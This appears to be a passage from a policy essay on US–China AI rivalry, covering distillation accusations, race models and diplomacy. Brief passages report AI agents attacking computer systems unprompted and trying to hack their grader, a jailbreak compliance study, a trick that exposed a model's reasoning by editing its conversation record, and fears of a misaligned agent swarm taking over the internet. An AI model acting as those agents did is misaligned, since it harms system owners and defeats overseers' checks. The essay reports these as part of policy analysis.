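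The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in their advisory of 8 September. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took "billions of tokens" from American models and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide who they were. It also says that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

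Parts of the advisory don't fit the known dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025. DeepSeek could have used some of them for later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI released that model with open weights.

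The main charge may still be true despite these problems, since several American labs have independently accused Chinese companies and the agencies may have classified evidence. But the claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development calls for caution, because the advisory does not include an estimate of how much of any model's training data came from American models.

### Would the lead be a year to 18 months?

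In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, said the American lead was six to nine months and could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models, according to Seth. By his figures, distillation shortened the lead by 3 to 12 months.

To support that estimate, Anthropic would need to know how good Chinese models would have been without distillation. The counts of accounts and exchanges in its February report show that Chinese labs wanted Claude's answers, but not how much those answers improved their models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which strongly supports action against distillation, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

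Clark's account offers some indirect support. If the lead was 18 months before R1 and DeepSeek built R1 through distillation, the lost year would roughly match Chhabra's estimate. But *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, not to copying. Just Security says the apparent gains did not rest on engineering "alone", which is compatible with Fedasiuk's view.

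The timing of China's progress also fits poorly with Chhabra's argument. SCSP reproduces an Epoch AI chart that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The three agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the fall came before most of the distillation they describe. The lead then grew as more Chinese labs took up distillation.

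This does not prove Chhabra wrong. Chinese labs may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and without distillation the gap might have grown further in 2025. SCSP says the chart cannot separate Chinese engineering from copying. Chhabra's estimate is a guess, though a reasonable one by someone with access to private data.

Better evidence may come from Anthropic's efforts to block distillation. Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week for facilitating it. If Chinese progress slowed sharply after such blocking, that would support his argument. But the US government announced further limits on chip sales to China in November 2026, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

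### The replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported the February charges. DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, during *Nature*'s review of their R1 paper. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though V3's training data came from the web and probably contained some AI-generated text. Their answer does not cover the later campaigns against Claude.

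At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard method and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific.

*Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, accuses Washington of a double standard because American companies may distil Chinese open-weight models. But a company that publishes its weights generally invites others to build on them, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid distillation. The charge of inconsistency is stronger against the labs' own use of books and journalism. An analysis from Fudan University's AI governance centre attributes the accusations to American unease about Chinese open models. That unease may explain Washington's interest,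 but it doesn't explain the use of thousands of false accounts.

A more serious reply is that distillation happened but mattered less than claimed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk agrees with them, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He cites Moonshot's work on coordinating groups of agents as an example of a skill developed in China. The view that distillation is one factor among several is probably closer to the truth, because a distiller needs a strong model of its own, but it could still be a large factor.

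Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who tracks open models, objects in *The Distillation Panic* to treating a common technique as an attack. Universities and small companies use larger models' answers to train cheaper ones, and he worries that vague rules could discourage this work in the United States even if Congress had only China in mind. Fedasiuk adds that making models impossible to distil would protect two or three frontier labs and disadvantage every other developer. He would punish the organised fraud without restricting distillation itself.

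### An uncertain offence and the proposed remedies

Distillation is not illegal in itself. A distiller who breaks a lab's terms breaches its contract, but that contract is hard to enforce against a Chinese company that signed up through a reseller under a false name. Laws against computer fraud or trade secret theft might apply to some campaigns, but the White House doubts that they are adequate for distillation on this scale, according to the Taiwanese article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). Anthropic's request in May 2026 for a "legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal" also suggests that current law is unclear.

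In the April memo, the White House promised to share intelligence with the labs, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable, but it imposed no sanctions. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April. As Just Security explains, it would:

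- give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible and the networks that sell them false accounts;
- put the attackers on a public list;
- require officials to vote on adding them to the Entity List, whose members American companies need a licence to supply;
- allow the president to freeze their property, without obliging him to do so.

Just Security defends the president's discretion over sanctions, arguing that he could offer to withhold them if the copying stopped. The critics whom 何 describes object that the bill relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. They want the bill limited to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and they want a summary of the evidence against each company published. Publishing the summary would fix the bill's worst weakness, since much of the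 public evidence comes from labs that compete with the accused. Cloud companies have also complained about the cost of checking their customers.

The bill had still not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. A second bipartisan bill, introduced in the House in October, would have the government's standards agency write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against labs that built their models on "theft". But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. (Z.ai was already on it for other reasons.)

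Some advocates want further action on chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, asks the White House to address the link between distillation and access to advanced semiconductors. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls would limit it. Training on another model's answers does require them, but collecting those answers takes mainly accounts and money, and distillation appeals to labs because it gets more out of the chips they already have.

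The labs can take some measures against distillation without Congress. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing Claude's record of a conversation, a trick that could expose its reasoning, and strengthened the barriers between its models. The three agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. Without good detection, this could harm legitimate customers. A university testing Claude with thousands of similar questions might be mistaken for a distiller and never learn that its answers were worse. The labs also want to share more information about attackers with one another, but their lawyers worry that antitrust law forbids it. Just Security suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance allowing narrow exchanges of security information, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

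## Whether a larger American lead would make AI safer

Anthropic wants to stop distillation because it narrows the American lead, and it argues that a wider lead would also make AI safer. If Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments to delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. It argues that a wide lead would give American labs time to be careful. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China will go best if the US is far ahead. It prefers that American labs lead because it thinks Chinese labs take less care.

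### How careful Chinese labs are

Anthropic first says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results of tests for whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic does not name the 13 labs in the text or explain the count. The figure also covers only published results, and a lab can test a model without publishing them.

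The second figure comes from CAISI, which gave models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique (a way to get round a model's refusals). DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1, complied with 94% of them, while the American comparison models complied with 8%. This is better evidence because it measures what the models did, though it covers only one technique and one Chinese developer. Newer results support it. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about such weapons far less often than American models did. In July, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the British and American hacking tests.

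Chinese labs probably do less than American labs to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to want their models to be weaker, especially since the labs often publish the weights. But it doesn't show that a close race made them careless, or that American labs would be more careful if China were further behind.

Refusing bad requests is also different from keeping control of an AI system, and American labs have had serious failures of control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

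A wider lead might even make Chinese labs less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster and helped them catch up. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A player in an experiment has far less to lose than a company or a state, so this is weak evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot. But Anthropic does not address this possibility in its argument.

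### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers some theoretical support for Anthropic's claim. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

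A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must set its own more than D lower to overtake, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The second team therefore does better by overtaking when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader chooses D/e, the highest safety level that gives its rival no reason to overtake, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e.

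| Lead (D) | Leader's safety at e = 0.4 | At e = 0.8 | At e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 50% if enmity is 0.4 and 80% if enmity is 1. A bigger lead always helps if enmity stays the same. But if the lead and enmity both double, from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.8, the chance of disaster stays at 50%. Chip controls could increase both, because they hold China back and anger Beijing, but the model can't show which effect is larger.

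The paper also makes strong assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once, can't respond to what the other does, and can't negotiate with or attack the other. It assumes that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, so only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, a Chinese lab in second place can still do harm, for instance by publishing a model that helps criminals hack into networks.

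The lead matters only if the teams can see it, because it doesn't appear in the formulas for the two cases where they can't. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team could have. (When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.) If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1.

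Surprisingly, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know least about capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Real labs are somewhere in between, since they can test each other's released models but not those still used only internally.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about secrecy by letting two firms change speed at any time. In its model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. In one example, racing would raise both firms' profits by about 20% a year, and safety research can keep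 up with half the racing speed. Both firms then do better by slowing down together once the risk from racing exceeds the equivalent of about 10% a year. But over a range of risks they may race anyway, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

In the older model, knowing about a close rival only does harm, because the leader can respond only by cutting its precautions in advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also hold back when its rival does, which seems closer to how labs behave. They wrote mainly about companies but think their results might apply to the US and China. In the cautious outcome, the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. It may therefore have to give up its lead to stay safe.

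Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and in ChinAI he cites Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, and their result on leads supports Anthropic's position. Ding's argument about chip controls is better. He thinks they would undermine cooperation with China, particularly if chips turn out to be a good way to verify an agreement.

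### The case against racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a developer is safe only while its AI's capabilities stay within the range the developer can handle. The developer has to hold back when the AI is about to exceed that range, and a race makes this harder. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If progress goes twice as fast, each generation of AI can help with that research for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it.

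This is a strong argument against gaining a lead by speeding up American labs, as Lehane and Zuckerberg want. It is weaker against chip controls, which could lengthen the lead by slowing China.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) does apply to chip controls. It argues that the main reason for racing to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give one state decisive power, its rival has a reason to attack before that state gets it. An American monopoly could also help someone inside the United States seize power.

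In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written with Matthew Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum again warn that the United States could be overtaken, that a race could lead to war, and that people could lose control of AI altogether.

China looks unlikely to overtake the US in the near future, since the US has about nine times as much computing power. The main risk to the American lead is theft. Parrack notes that American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state, so China could erase much of the lead overnight by stealing a model or the research behind it.

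Rendall and colleagues are cautious in judging the danger of war. They point out that both countries have nuclear weapons and that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so neither government is likely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. An AI race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". A lead that promised military dominance, the kind Amodei originally wanted the democracies to have, might provoke an attack, though a six-month lead on benchmarks probably wouldn't.

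Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra safety work to prevent loss of control over AI. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would want to do this, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. This is their best objection, because a lead makes AI safer only if someone is willing to use it for safety.

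In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Aschenbrenner also expected China to accept a deal once it was clear that America would win. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any slowdown agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that Washington must be ready to use threats to get a deal that binds both sides. If he is right, a large lead could make a deal harder to reach, since China would lose more by accepting the existing gap.

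### How much time a lead can buy

In September 2026 Amodei called for the labs to slow down. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to learn how to control them.

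But according to Bauschard, he also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The best estimates put that lead at about six to eight months, which is too short for a one-year slowdown. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to have by 2028 would be long enough, but it might come too late, because Amodei feared that a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

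Amodei's limit may be too strict. *America First*, a newsletter post, argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model and asks whether the country could slow down alone. If Chinese labs depend on distillation as much as Anthropic believes, they would also slow down once American models improved more slowly.

Parrack argues that America's lasting advantage is its computing power, so it doesn't need to keep all of its lead in research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival, which would make its research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. An American lab whose models were level with its rival's could therefore match the rival's pace with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety work and customers. Parrack calls his analysis preliminary, and it would be less reassuring if China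 pooled its chips or export controls failed. He also thinks a steadier pace might lose a lab little time, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

The labs have rarely used a lead to slow down. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated that America was 18 months ahead before R1 appeared, which is within the range Anthropic now wants. Most top labs did volunteer for government testing in that period. But in 2024, while America apparently had a wide lead, opponents of California's SB 1047 argued against the safety law by warning that it would let China get ahead.

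Anthropic came closest to using a lead for safety in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. This delayed wider access to the model but doesn't seem to have slowed development much, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release came after safety problems, so they are poor evidence that it chose to give up a lead.

In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These evaluators could check whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down. However, Amodei left limits on the pace of progress to a later step that requires the whole industry to coordinate.

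### Whether the race is with China or among American labs

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how safely the leading team develops AI depends on its lead over the second-place team, whatever country that team is in. In 2026 the closest rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both American. Each company's models became much better at hacking in April, while the best Chinese open models remained months behind.

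The model assumes that every team has the same enmity, but American labs may mind losing to each other less than they would mind losing to China. If enmity varied, the leader's safety would be limited by the rival with the lowest ratio of distance behind the leader to enmity. Suppose an American rival is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.3, so the American rival sets the limit, and doubling the lead over China would not increase the leader's safety. If the American rival's enmity were only 0.1, its ratio would be 0.5. The Chinese rival would then set the limit, and a wider lead over China would increase safety.

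The number of competitors also affects the risk. In the model, under maximum enmity, full knowledge and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Several American labs can therefore create a dangerous race even without a Chinese competitor.

The labs' own accounts suggest that competition at home matters a great deal. Amodei writes of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". ABC News notes that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition among them has driven some of the technology's biggest advances. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI postponed its sale while it worked on safety. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the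 Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

Other evidence suggests that China matters too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier labs wrote that both companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Anthropic has also said a meaningful slowdown would require several labs "in multiple countries" to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

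Domestic competition probably affects the labs' everyday pace more than competition with China does, because their closest rivals for customers and investors are American. Competition with China has more influence on whether the US government intervenes. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. When he called for it, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that there could be no moratorium without losing the edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they build, but he also stressed staying ahead of China. A wider lead might make officials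 more willing to restrain all the American labs at once, though Johnson opposed a moratorium even with the lead the US held in 2026.

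## Whether race talk brings about the race

When House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium for fear that the US would lose its edge over China, he assumed that China would race whatever Washington did. Some critics think China may start racing if Americans keep acting as though it already is.

The worry is nearly as old as the labs' use of the China argument. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation. Writing in November 2017, four months after Beijing published its AI plan, they accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions.

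Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now a professor at Cambridge, returned to the subject in a 2026 book chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Transformer, he calls this story dangerous partly because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that people make true by acting on it.

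Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. American companies and officials declare that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence.
2. Washington acts on this by restricting China's access to chips and removing restraints on American labs.
3. Beijing concludes that the United States wants to contain China.
4. China puts more money, chips and secrecy into frontier AI.
5. Americans cite China's effort as proof that they were right.

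The argument also assumes that China would hold back if it thought the United States would do the same. If China would race anyway, American talk of a race does not change that decision.

### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call the middle of this chain the security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself. Its rival cannot be sure the steps are defensive, so it responds with steps of its own, and both end up less safe even if neither wanted a conflict. An American official may see chip controls as a way to keep dangerous technology from a foreign army, while a Chinese official may see them as an attempt to hold back China's economy. China then builds its own chips, and some Americans take this as evidence that it wants to dominate AI.

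AI makes intentions harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Public documents can also mislead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A Chinese analyst could have cited that recommendation as evidence of an American race to AGI, and it would have been better evidence than Altman had for a Chinese project in 2017.

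TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a contest over AI. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The exercise illustrates the security dilemma, but it provides little evidence of what Beijing would do because the moderator set the odds.

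Export controls can alarm a rival and create a security dilemma even if nobody talks about a race. If China sped up because of the controls, the critics would still have to show that race talk caused the controls.

### How far the talk changes American policy

Biden's officials thought about AI in terms of China. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with his senior team "came back to China", according to Transformer. But the 2022 export controls came mainly from researchers, think tanks and government, before the labs were lobbying hard for them. A paper by He and Heeks likewise finds that state actors and policy commentators did most to promote the idea of an "AI cold war", because they saw AI as a security matter.

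Trump's AI Action Plan begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance", which the government's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* repeats. Five months after publishing the plan, Trump agreed to the sale of H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

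The talk had a more direct effect on an executive order about AI oversight in May 2026. The White House had drafted the order after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking capabilities alarmed officials. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft, most of which concerned the government's own defences, including federal networks, cybersecurity hiring, and a Treasury-led clearing house for finding and fixing software flaws.

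The disputed section would have let developers give the government and "trusted partners" access to their most capable models before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this access could begin up to 90 days early. The National Security Agency would have led the classified testing to decide which models qualified. Participation would have been voluntary, and the drafters added a sentence ruling out compulsory licensing.

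The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March, had called him that morning. Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary scheme would turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly made similar calls.

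Anthropic and OpenAI, which had spent years warning officials about China, had indicated that they favoured the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign it too. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had gone further that week and asked for compulsory testing. So the China argument helped block a policy that two of the argument's main promoters supported.

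China may not have been Trump's main reason. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that he "just hates regulation", and the fear of licensing would make sense even without a foreign rival. The objection about speed has some merit, since 90 days is a large part of a six-to-eight-month lead. But the review would have delayed only a model's public release, and the lab could have kept using the model for its own research. Labs could also have declined to take part.

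Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Review was still voluntary but could now last only 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The objections therefore delayed the policy by 12 days and probably shortened the review period by two-thirds. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists protecting American technology from foreign adversaries among the order's aims.

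The episode suggests that race talk could bring about a race without changing anything in Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that a race to AGI was already under way, but among American companies. If fear of China persuades officials to leave those companies alone, the companies can race faster whether or not a Chinese company joins in.

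### Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April, three weeks before the cancelled signing, Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol about the dangers of advanced AI. His guests were Max Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue said the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" that the US and China were in an AI race, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He proposed that scientists from both countries work together on safety standards and technical protocols. Zeng warned that nobody had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe.

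Before Sanders convened US and Chinese scientists to discuss AI, Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. The investor Marc Andreessen also objected. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). A Washington Post editorial then called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

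Fox News stressed that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry. That is a fair reason not to treat his denial of a race as independent evidence, but it isn't a good reason to avoid talking to him, since any agreement would need the support of people Beijing listens to.

A week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that, despite the criticism, the two governments were considering putting AI on the agenda of a summit in Beijing. Transformer adds that Bessent himself was expected to lead the official discussions.

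### What changed in China

The October 2022 controls strengthened China's existing push to make its own chips, but they do not seem to have turned it into a race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the Chinese government was increasing the supply of computing power and data for large and small firms, and wanted industry to adopt AI. They saw no sign of a Manhattan-style project, and thought most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent.

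The White House released the AI Action Plan in July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who attended the conference, told Transformer that one Chinese participant had complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is the most direct evidence that American race talk affected a debate inside China, but it is one person's remark, reported secondhand.

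Advocates of safety rules still had some success. Premier Li Qiang used the same conference to announce a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity". Xue told Sanders's panel that a group of Chinese AI companies had signed updated voluntary safety commitments in Shanghai that year. Zeng described new rules from ten ministries on AI that imitates people, including limits on how it interacts with children. But rules on children and chatbots do little to control a model that might escape human oversight, so people worried about that may still have lost influence.

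Chinese officials and state media treated Anthropic's and Amodei's proposals of 2026 as hostile. This supports the claim that American policy makes China suspicious, at least in public statements, where officials have reason to sound offended. There is less evidence that China has changed what it builds. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, days after the White House had accused it of distillation. A government racing for a decisive weapon would probably have stopped its best lab from releasing them.

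Some evidence fits better with the idea that race talk brings about the race. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 also mentions AGI, though cautiously. These are small signs, and Chinese officials could have become more interested in AGI simply because AI had improved.

Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology is a clearer case of an American official's words affecting Chinese policy. Beijing then discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips, apparently in response, but this left Chinese labs with fewer good chips in the short run.

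### Rivalry without the rhetoric

The United States and China were competing over AI before the labs said much about it. American defence circles noticed Beijing's AI plan as soon as it appeared in July 2017. According to Transformer, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. Zuckerberg did not make the argument to the Senate until the following year.

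Ó hÉigeartaigh could answer that he is criticising a narrower story, about a race to superintelligence, and that "US-associated actors" includes officials and defence contractors as well as labs. That is a good answer, but it limits how much he can attribute to the story. If ordinary rivalry would have led to the chip controls and China's push to make its own chips anyway, talk of superintelligence added little to either.

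Verity Harding takes a middle position in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. She argues that competition between nations over AI is inevitable, but that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and reduces opportunities for collaboration. In the same collection, the military historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real geopolitical need. The two views are compatible, because a politician can use the language of an arms race to win domestic support for a policy that rivalry alone would not have justified.

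Governments may also pay more attention to what AI can do than to what people say about it. Trump's officials talked about winning the race throughout 2025 and 2026, but when Mythos Preview appeared, its abilities made them more cautious, and they began drafting an order on testing and considering talks with Beijing. But a government that already believes it is in a race may see the same model mainly as something to catch up with.

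### The talks of 2026

In mid-September Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but diplomacy continued. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

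ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs". It contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. Four days later the White House announced an executive order and an accord with industry. Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

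Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

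These talks show that race rhetoric does not prevent dialogue. They are weaker evidence that it does no harm, because no published outcome limits what either country may build. Rivals can want a way to report accidents and still race. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. A stricter test would be whether both governments would agree to give something up, such as by accepting a limit on AI training that inspectors could check. An American president who had promised to win the race would find such an agreement harder to defend at home than talks.

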